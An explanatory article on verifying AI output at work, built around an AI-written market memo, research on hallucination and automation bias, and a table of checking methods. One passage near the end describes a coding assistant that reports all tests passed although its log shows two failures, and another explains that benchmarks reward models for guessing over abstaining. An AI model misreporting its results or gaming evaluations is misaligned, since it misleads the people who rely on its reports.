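# How professionals verify AI output before passing it on to others

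## What happens when AI output is passed on at work

Generative AI models write text, analysis or code in response to requests in ordinary language. Professionals use them to draft memos, summarize research, build spreadsheets and look up law. They then send much of this AI output, including any citations, to a colleague, a client or a court, usually under their own names. The recipients may act on it or send it further.

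In August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI in their jobs a few times a week or more, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running record of workplace use. In the second quarter of the year, about half of the workers who used AI at all used it for writing and editing, and about half used it for search or research, Kemp reported for Gallup in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the economists Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked US workers about the particular tasks in their jobs and found that use is heaviest in management, business, finance and computing. They called adoption "widespread but shallow" because within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers use AI. Someone reading a colleague's memo therefore can't safely guess whether a model wrote it.

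### One figure from a market memo

Suppose a consulting firm's client is thinking of building refrigerated warehouses in a country where it has never operated. A manager at the firm asks an analyst for background by the next morning. The analyst asks a model for a two-page memo, with sources, on the size, growth and main competitors of the country's cold-storage market.

A minute or two later she has the memo, with headings and a table of five competitors. It gives the market size as $420 million in 2025 and growth as 10% a year, citing a trade association's annual report. She skims it. The numbers seem about right for the industry, she recognizes two of the companies, and the prose is cleaner than her own would have been at that hour. She changes a heading, cuts a paragraph and emails the memo to the manager with the line "Background on cold storage, as requested."

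The manager reads it, likes the growth figure, and puts "10% a year" in the client presentation, with the firm's name as the source. The client's finance director then copies the 10% into the spreadsheet the company will use to help decide whether to build the warehouses.

In the first handover, the analyst is the sender, the person who passes AI output to someone else, edited or not. The manager is the recipient, the person who gets the work and may rely on it. By the next day, the manager is also a sender, though he may not know he is passing on AI output.

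Provenance, the record of where a piece of work came from and who or what produced it, gets lost along the way. The analyst knows that a model wrote the memo and that she only skimmed it, but the manager knows only that his analyst sent it, and the client knows only the name of the firm. The manager also left out the citation when he copied the number without its footnote. Nobody lied, but the figure looks better supported on the slide than it did on the analyst's screen.

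This loss of information seems to be common. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research on shared work and noted that employees treat AI as a private assistant, and that recipients do not always learn that a model helped produce what they receive. They add that most studies have looked at the person using the tool, although someone else often has to work with the result. When the result is workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task, the recipient also has to do the work that the sender avoided.

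The 10% figure may still be accurate, in which case the analyst has saved an evening and the client has lost nothing. Whether the analyst had good reason to expect that depends partly on how the sentence was produced.

### How a model produces text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, adjusting the numbers inside the model so that its predictions improve. To write a memo, the finished model calculates how probable each possible next word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) is given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

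At this stage of training, nobody labels the sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the consequence by comparing spelling with birthdays. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a model that has seen enough text stops misspelling words. The birthday of a particular person's pet follows no pattern, so even a very capable model can't predict it if the date is rare or absent in the training text. The model can still produce a date, because it has seen many similar sentences that contain one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

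Like a pet's birthday, and unlike spelling, the growth rate of one country's cold-storage market is hard for a model to infer from patterns in text. But business writing is full of sentences saying that a market grew by some percentage according to some association, so a model can reproduce that form flawlessly with any number. A false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact in this way is called a hallucination.

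Many workplace tools now let the model search the web or open documents before it answers, so it doesn't have to recall numbers from memory. But the model still generates its description of what a document says, and that description can be wrong.

Developers train models further after the word-prediction stage, and could in principle teach them to answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests count right answers and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its 2025 models, both since superseded, on a test of short factual questions. The older model answered 99% of the questions, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer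 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone puts the older model two points ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are avoidable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but that developers will keep getting guesses as long as the main tests reward guessing.

AI guesses often don't sound like guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete form and one with the key detail removed. In a question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, "this chief" replaced his name. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Answers with a hedge were wrong more often (64%, against 40% for those without one), but a 40% error rate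 is too high to trust an answer because it sounds sure. The questions were hard and the models had little or no reasoning time, so these error rates are a poor guide to the best commercial systems, but the weak link between tone and accuracy still matters for the memo.

When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they picked an interpretation and answered, and only about 6% of those answers mentioned the assumption or the gap. Professionals often leave out such details. The analyst, for example, did not specify whether "cold storage" should include warehouses that supermarkets run for themselves, or whether growth meant revenue or floor space. If the model made those choices for her, the memo may not show it.

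Polish is a less reliable sign of effort in a model's writing, because a model's prose is equally polished whether the number is right or wrong. When a person has written the page, polish is a reasonable clue, since someone who took trouble over the sentences may well have taken trouble over the facts.

### Four ways the figure could be wrong

People who have heard of AI errors mostly know about them in a general way. In a US survey from May 2025, 70% of respondents thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and majorities thought it at least sometimes gets facts wrong or makes up things that do not exist (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The analyst probably believes this too, but she can't tell from it which sentence to check or what kind of error to look for, and the "10% a year" could be wrong in several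 different ways.

The trade association's report might not exist. Invented sources are the most notorious AI error, largely because courts have penalized lawyers for filing briefs that cited nonexistent cases. An invented report can look convincing, with a plausible title, publisher and year, but it is about the easiest error to expose because a search for the report finds nothing.

The memo may also cite a real report but describe it incorrectly. The 10% might cover only the capital region, refer to floor space, or be the association's forecast for 2030 rather than a measurement. A person in a hurry who searches for the report will find a working link and a respectable association, and may take that as confirmation. Only someone who opens the report and finds the passage will see that it does not support the memo's sentence.

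A calculation or inference can be wrong even when its source is accurate. If the report correctly gives the market as $300 million in 2021 and $420 million in 2025, the market grew 40% in four years. Dividing 40 by four gives the memo's figure of 10% a year, but growth compounds, so the correct annual rate is about 8.8%. The citation is real and the quotation is accurate, so only someone who redoes the arithmetic will find the mistake. An inference without numbers can fail in the same way, such as the memo's claim, based on past growth, that the market "will continue to expand".

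The fourth error is omission. The memo is right that the market grew, the report it cites exists, and the arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out that the government is ending the subsidy that paid for most of the new warehouses. Because the memo contains no false statement, this is not a hallucination, and checking each sentence against its source would not reveal it. Yet it could be the most damaging of the four errors for a client deciding whether to build. Finding the omission takes knowledge of the market that the memo doesn't supply. The manager asked for the memo because he lacked that knowledge, so he is poorly placed to notice what is missing.

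### Capable and uneven

The leading models of late 2026 can complete long professional tasks, and a market memo is a simple one by comparison. They have also helped produce computer-checked results on famous mathematical problems. But a model that succeeds at a very hard task may make mistakes on one a child could do, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier".

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured the unevenness directly with a test of 544 questions that are easy to explain and need no expertise. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, order or layout. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times.

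The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, compared with about 91% on the original questions for human volunteers, who worked without calculators or other aids. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a set correctly on all four tries. By that standard, the five best averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. They solved some version of nearly every set at least once, but not every version every time.

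The analyst sees only one answer, not how the model would have responded to the same request an hour later or to a slightly different one. Her evidence about its reliability therefore comes mostly from earlier occasions when the output turned out fine. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that this evidence is weaker than it feels. When one of the dozen best models failed anywhere in a set, it usually failed on just one of the four versions and got the other three right on all six tries. Failure on one version only weakly predicted failure on the others. If the analyst got a sound memo on cold storage in one country and now asks for the same thing about the country next door, she is assuming that success on one request carries over to a similar one, which was not always true in these tests.

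Asking again would help somewhat. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, which a second try might expose. The other half came from questions that the model got wrong all six times.

The 97% figure does not measure how likely a given sentence in the memo is to be true. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development, and they gave the models no search or other tools. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which a text memo may not involve. On text-only questions, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% by the sixteen-out-of-sixteen standard. Nobody can convert these results into an error rate for market research, where the questions are harder to answer but the model can look things up.

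Whatever the true error rate is, small risks add up over many claims. If a memo makes 20 factual claims and each independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 54%. At 99% per claim, it is still only 82%. The manager takes only a single figure, so at 97% he will be fine nearly every time, which makes the habit of skipping the check hard to break. But a firm that gives clients 200 such figures in a year would expect about six of them to be wrong.

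Those six might not stand out, either. Kelly and colleagues found that when models got a question wrong, Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Even if a hedge does appear in the memo, the manager may leave it out of the slide, which has room for little more than "10% a year".

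## Automation bias and how it differs from reasonable reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it decades before chatbots, after encountering the problem mostly in aircraft cockpits. It is hard to distinguish from reasonable reliance because the definition concerns how someone reached a decision, while the records available to researchers and employers usually show only the decision and whether it was right. For example, six errors among the 200 AI-generated figures a firm gives clients in a year are not enough to show whether the firm was careless or relied sensibly on a good source that sometimes fails.

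### Errors in the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s. Airlines were handing more and more of the flying to computers to reduce human error, and the two suspected that the computers would introduce new errors. In a 1998 paper with colleagues, which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, they traced these errors to the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A pilot uses such a heuristic, or mental shortcut, when they act on a warning light without checking the gauges.

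The shortcut can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong automated instruction, either without checking other information or in spite of it, for example by copying a wrong "10% a year" out of the cold-storage memo. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it, for example by overlooking the end of the warehouse subsidy because the memo doesn't mention it.

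Mosier and colleagues had already seen pilots make errors of commission in a 1992 simulation of an engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this design in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they also watched a map and four gauges. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events on the map or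 gauges. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail, but that the map and gauges never did. They had programmed the aid to miss six of the events and to give a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Ordinary inattention cannot explain these misses, because the students without the aid caught nearly all of the same events with no prompting. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and almost a quarter followed all six.

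The 1999 abstract leads with the finding that people without the aid outperformed people with it. In the NASA report, this is true only for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. If all the events mattered equally, the students were better off relying on the aid. The case for calling their behavior biased is that they could easily have done better still by also glancing at the gauges, but mostly did not.

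### Complacency, overreliance and surrender

Automation complacency, a term that overlaps with automation bias, means poor monitoring of a machine that one expects to work. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and proposed a single model for them. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A student who is busy with the joystick and stops looking at the gauges is complacent, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the aid then gives a wrong instruction and she obeys it, she has made an error of commission.

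However, automation bias can also occur when people have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in people doing single tasks such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. An analyst working only on a memo is closer to these people than to the student with the joystick.

Overreliance, the broadest of the terms, means accepting AI output that one should have rejected or checked, whatever the cause. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and contrasted it with "disuse", the neglect of automation that works better than its operators believe. Automation bias is one of several causes of overreliance. Time pressure is another. If a firm allows ten minutes for a job that takes an hour, people will accept output they know they should check.

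Alberdi and colleagues (2009) studied people who use computer alerts, including in health care, and argued that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people into choosing the wrong remedy. An employer who hears that staff rely too much on a tool will probably send them on a course, which doesn't address every cause of the errors. Some errors may have little to do with reliance. For example, if a tumor is faint enough for the software to miss, a radiologist working alone might also have missed it. Only a comparison with people who work without the tool can show how many of the errors it causes.

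Researchers also disagree about why people follow automated suggestions. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias to excessive trust in the machine. In a 2000 paper, Skitka and her colleagues attribute it mainly to the wish to save mental effort, which doesn't depend on how good people think the machine is. Jovchevski and colleagues draw on this disagreement to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak bias, people follow the suggestion without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to get. In strong bias, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the suggestion anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues see weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as undue deference to the machine. The two would probably need different remedies, since people with weak bias need to be persuaded to open the source, which people with strong bias have already read.

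Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the newest term, "cognitive surrender," for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the user stops reasoning and takes the answer as her own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole. They also consider it a broader disposition than automation bias, which they say concerns particular errors. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because "minimal scrutiny" is very close to what Mosier and Skitka had in mind in the 1990s. But the term also covers cases that a count of errors leaves out, such as when an analyst pastes in a figure without thinking about it and nobody notices because the figure is correct.

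### Why one accepted error proves little

Suppose the analyst's model gives the right figure 97 times in 100, and her own hurried web search would give it 90 times. If she always takes the model's figure, she will pass on three errors per 100 figures instead of ten. When someone finds the correct figure for one of those three, they will ask why she believed a machine, but no one will bring up the errors she avoided. Reasonable reliance on a usually accurate source will sometimes lead to mistakes, so a mistake alone is weak evidence that the reliance was unreasonable.

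On one philosophical account that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, a bias is a systematic departure from a standard of correctness, so a single error can't establish one. For automation bias, they add the condition that evidence against the automated suggestion was available at the time. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if his instruments display conflicting readings, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. Jovchevski and colleagues would also excuse an operator whose workload was unreasonable.

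The memo shows why this condition matters. Suppose the 10% figure is wrong and the trade association's report, one click away, gives 8.8%. If the analyst never opened the report, she showed weak automation bias. She had a whole evening for a two-page memo, so workload is a poor excuse. If she opened it, saw 8.8%, and kept the 10% because she assumed the model had newer data, she showed strong automation bias. But if the association had printed 10% by mistake, she would have passed on a false figure without any bias, and opening the report would only have seemed to confirm it.

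The manager thought the memo was his analyst's own work. He may have trusted her too much, but he wasn't deferring to a machine, so his mistake isn't automation bias, even though it gave the client the same wrong number.

The missing subsidy fits the definition less well. In a cockpit, the gauge is next to the automated aid, and everyone agrees that the pilot should look at it. Evidence of the subsidy is presumably on some government website, but it is hard to say whether it was "available" to an analyst who didn't know the subsidy existed. Errors of omission are easy to count in a simulation where an experimenter has planted six opportunities for them, but in ordinary office work two careful people could disagree about whether one has occurred.

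People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion. They tend to distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Specialists who reject good advice make errors too, so low acceptance of AI output doesn't prove good judgment. Better evidence would be that people accept output much more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

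### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, measured that margin in three experiments. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

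Participants in the AI groups could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared next to the questions. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants typed in their own final answers and could ignore the chatbot at any point.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Participants with a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (the abstract rounds the loss to 15). These figures include the questions on which participants did not consult the chatbot, nearly half of the total. When they consulted it, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right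 and 79.8% if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good answers from bad to some extent, but the difference was only 13 points.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% in the group without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, which asked for confidence after every question, people were equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to be right or wrong. Answers given with more confidence were still more often correct, but people's confidence did not indicate when the chatbot was wrong.

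In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. In the third, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. The table gives the share of correct answers in all three experiments. For the second, the chatbot columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice.

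| Experiment and condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2: 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Everyone did worse under time pressure. But people with a correct chatbot and a time limit did much better than people with no chatbot and no time limit, which partly explains why busy professionals use one. The time limit had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without), though it did make it harder for those who rejected a wrong answer to find the right one.

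Monetary rewards and feedback helped more. People who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected that answer 42% of the time, up from 20%. Shaw and Nave introduced them together, so their effects can't be separated. People without the chatbot also improved, by 22 points, so part of the effect was that people tried harder at the puzzles. Even so, participants who used the chatbot regularly scored 44 points lower when it was wrong than when it was right.

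Shaw and Nave analyzed 9,593 answers from 1,372 people in total, including those from a small online replication of the first experiment. The odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right. People who said they trusted AI were more easily misled, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or who enjoy effortful thinking were less so.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern surrender. Their figures clearly show that people's accuracy depended heavily on the chatbot's, but show less clearly how people reached their answers. In 73% of the cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the person's final answer matched the chatbot's, and Shaw and Nave class these cases as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of for themselves. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at 10 cents and then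 saw the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered, even though she had made the mistake herself. People without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, so the 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm than the 80% of wrong answers that people followed.

It is also debatable whether the participants were unreasonable. Nobody had told them that the chatbot was rigged, and in the first two experiments they got no feedback that could have revealed it. Even in the third, someone who consulted it on half of the questions would have had only about three chances to learn that it was unreliable. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

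Judged crudely, by average score, the policy even helped people in the first experiment. Those with the chatbot got about 51% correct across its right and wrong answers, five points more than those without it. These figures imply that, if people kept using it the same way, a chatbot would raise their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The advantage disappeared when rewards and feedback gave people a reason to try. Participants then scored 63% with the chatbot available and 64% without it. A chatbot that was wrong half the time didn't help people who were making an effort, and they would have done better to use it only where they could tell it was right.

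The participants weren't professionals at work. They came from a university laboratory's pool and an online panel, and had no stake in the puzzles beyond, at most, a small payment. Nobody was going to act on their answers. Shaw and Nave list personal accountability among the influences that still need testing, and a professional who signs her work has much more of it than an anonymous participant. On the other hand, the puzzles were unusually easy to check. Participants could have found the error in the 10-cent answer with a minute of arithmetic, which isn't enough to check the growth rate of a foreign market.

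### Physicians and planted errors

Doctors know more about their subject than puzzle-solvers do about theirs, and a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 tested whether that knowledge protects them from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes the trial. It recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write requests to them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use conventional reference sources as well as recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation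 Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

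The published trial has the same sample and design, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes it, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the recommendations. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, other sources to hand, and recent training in exactly this danger. Time pressure as severe as Shaw and Nave's can't account for the result, and neither can ignorance of the fact that models make mistakes. (A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a prompt during the task would help.)

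Experiments with other kinds of medical AI have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, a smaller drop but still one of 36 percentage points.

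"Bias" may be too strong a word here too. The radiologists had just seen the product get ten out of ten right, which Dratsch and colleagues had arranged to build their trust, so some added trust was reasonable. But each radiologist also had the mammogram on the screen and could rate it without help. Following a suggestion that the image contradicted is much closer to what Mosier and Skitka described than following a chatbot on a question one can't answer.

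### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that their trial shows only the ordinary effect of wrong information on reasoning. A doctor who reads a false statement in a textbook, or hears one from a consultant, will also reason worse than a doctor given a true one. If so, the physicians scored lower because the information was wrong, not because it came from AI.

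The trial's design leaves it open to this reply. Both groups received AI recommendations, and the groups differed only in whether the recommendations contained errors. The experiment can therefore show that the errors did harm, but not that the harm was worse because they came from a machine. It also had no group without recommendations, so some of the 14 points may reflect help that the unaltered group received and the other group lacked in three cases. A physician who spotted and rejected every planted error would still have been at a disadvantage against a colleague with good recommendations.

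Shaw and Nave's experiments did include people without AI, so they could separate the gain from the loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that made the same comparison. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, and incorrect support lowered accuracy below the professionals' unaided level. This shows that wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice for professionals too, but it doesn't answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because wrong advice from a person might do the same.

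To answer them, the experimenters would need another group of physicians who received the same errors in the same words, but attributed to a human colleague. If those physicians lost just as many points, the loss would not be due to the advice coming from a machine. If they lost fewer, the original group had deferred more to the machine, but that alone would not make them biased. They might have believed, perhaps correctly, that GPT-4o is better at diagnosis than the average colleague. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to tell both groups that their adviser is right the same percentage of the time.

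A few studies come close to this design. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate regardless of its label. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI. The study predates today's chatbots, and a short note on an X-ray differs greatly from a page of fluent argument, but the result is what Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would predict.

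In an experiment described in her report to NASA, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. In each of 18 trials, the students learned how often the computer and the gauges were right and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their choices averaged 0.01. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

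Students also showed no overall preference for the computer in two further versions, about a car and a nuclear reactor. They did tend to favour whichever source implied that they should do something, such as shut the reactor down. In the flight simulation, the automated aid always prompted people to press a button, so this preference for action may explain some of the errors of commission there.

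Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have mostly failed to look at the other evidence. If they had looked and still preferred the machine, that preference should have appeared when she showed them both readings. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, she found little sign of strong automation bias and much of the weak kind. But her participants were students making imaginary choices, and the radiologists followed suggestions that contradicted the image in front of them, so the strong kind should not be ruled out.

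So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have a good case about how people weigh advice that they have read. Their objection is weaker against the errors of omission in the flight simulation. The aid failed to announce the six events that those students overlooked, but it gave no wrong information about them, and people who had the aid missed what people without it saw. One could answer that silence from a monitor that announces 94% of events is also information, and usually good information. But the students had gauges on the same screen and knew that the gauges were always right.

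A trial with physicians could use this design. Researchers would omit an important finding from the AI's recommendation, without adding anything false, and see whether doctors who read the recommendation miss what unaided doctors catch. If they did, false information could not explain the errors.

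## What counts as verification and how much is enough

Verification means testing a claim against something outside the output that contains it, such as a source, data or a running test. Reading only the output to see whether it looks right is a plausibility check. The students in Skitka's flight simulation could check the automated aid by glancing at gauges that never failed. An analyst with an AI-written memo has no such gauge, so she has to find something outside the memo to compare it with.

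Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, similarly treat verification as a further step beyond judging plausibility. Their examples are comparing output with external sources, consulting experts and checking cited references. They developed a 13-item questionnaire on how critically people use AI. People with higher scores used more kinds of verification and were better at telling true from false in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. The questionnaire also covers motivation and reflection, so the result can't show how much of the advantage came from verification.

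### What reading alone can settle

The analyst's skim of the cold-storage memo was a plausibility check. She asked herself whether growth of 10% a year was about right for the industry. It was, but so is the correct figure of 8.8%. Reading the memo takes almost no effort, and it would have helped if the memo had put growth at 100%, or at 10% in the text and 6% in the table. But a model's mistakes often look like what people in the field normally write. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who described their habits said they check output that looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may not verify output whose only errors are hard to spot.

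Some checks are hard to classify. For example, an experienced consultant might read the memo and remember that the official growth figure was 6%. This is verification because she is comparing the claim with something outside the memo, though it is only as reliable as her memory. If she only feels that 10% is normal, it is a plausibility check. A practical test is whether she could name what she compared the figure with.

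Asking the model "Are you sure?" does not verify a claim, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. But if the model responds by opening the trade association's report and the analyst reads the passage herself, she has verified the figure with the model's help.

People can also verify one thing about a claim and assume the rest. In July 2025, a lawyer in a New York shipping case used an AI program to outline a legal memorandum. According to the firm's explanation to the court, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), the lawyer looked up the cited cases in a legal database and confirmed that they were real and relevant, but never compared the quotations with the judges' opinions. Two of the quotations were fictitious. They stayed in the memorandum through more than eleven rounds of revision in about a week, presumably because everyone was improving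 the text rather than checking it against the cases. The judge accepted the firm's apology and took no further action.

### What each method can catch

The market memo could contain an invented source, a real source described incorrectly, a faulty calculation or inference, or a serious omission. The table shows how well six ways of checking would catch these errors.

| Method | Invented source | Misdescribed source | Faulty calculation or inference | Omission |
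|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cited source | Yes | Yes, if the checker reads the passage | Only if the source gives the right result | Rarely |
| Recalculate | No | No | Yes | No |
| Run tests (code and formulas) | No | No | Yes, in the cases tested | Only if someone tests for the missing part |
| Work the problem independently | Often | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| Ask a domain expert | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Best chance |
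| Ask a second model | If it can search | If it can open the source | Often | Sometimes |

Checking a source has to include reading the cited passage, and courts have had to say so explicitly as the errors have changed. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). In May, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that their legal authorities exist and are accurately cited (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). An equally strict check of the memo would find the misdescribed figure, but it couldn't show whether the trade association had measured the market correctly. It would reveal the end of the warehouse subsidy only if the report mentioned it.

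Recalculating takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the industry. To check the memo's growth rate, the analyst divides 420 by 300, takes the fourth root, and gets 1.088, or 8.8% a year. This tests only the arithmetic, which would still be correct if the model had invented both market sizes.

Checkers test code by running it on an input with a known answer. If a model has written a spreadsheet formula for annual growth, for example, an analyst can enter a market that grows from 100 to 121 in two years, for which the answer is 10%. A formula that wrongly divides total growth by the number of years will return 10.5%. But the wrong formula will pass if she tests it only on a market that grows from 100 to 110 in one year, because it will also return 10%.

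Someone also has to look at the test results. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways to check AI answers, opens with an illustration in which a coding assistant reports that all tests passed, although its log shows two failures. Even when results are reported accurately, tests can miss many defects. LeadDev cites 2008 research by Capers Jones, in which formal inspection of code found 60–65% of hidden defects and most forms of testing found around 30%. Those figures predate AI-written code, and a model that writes both the program and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both.

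Working the problem independently means producing an answer without relying on the model's, ideally before seeing it. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had the suggestion on the screen while they judged the mammogram. An analyst who first estimates growth from government statistics isn't influenced by the model's figure, and she may come across the subsidy while searching. If her figure differs from the model's, she knows that at least one is wrong, though not which. But she has then done most of the work she asked the model to do, so the method makes sense mainly for the few claims on which a decision depends.

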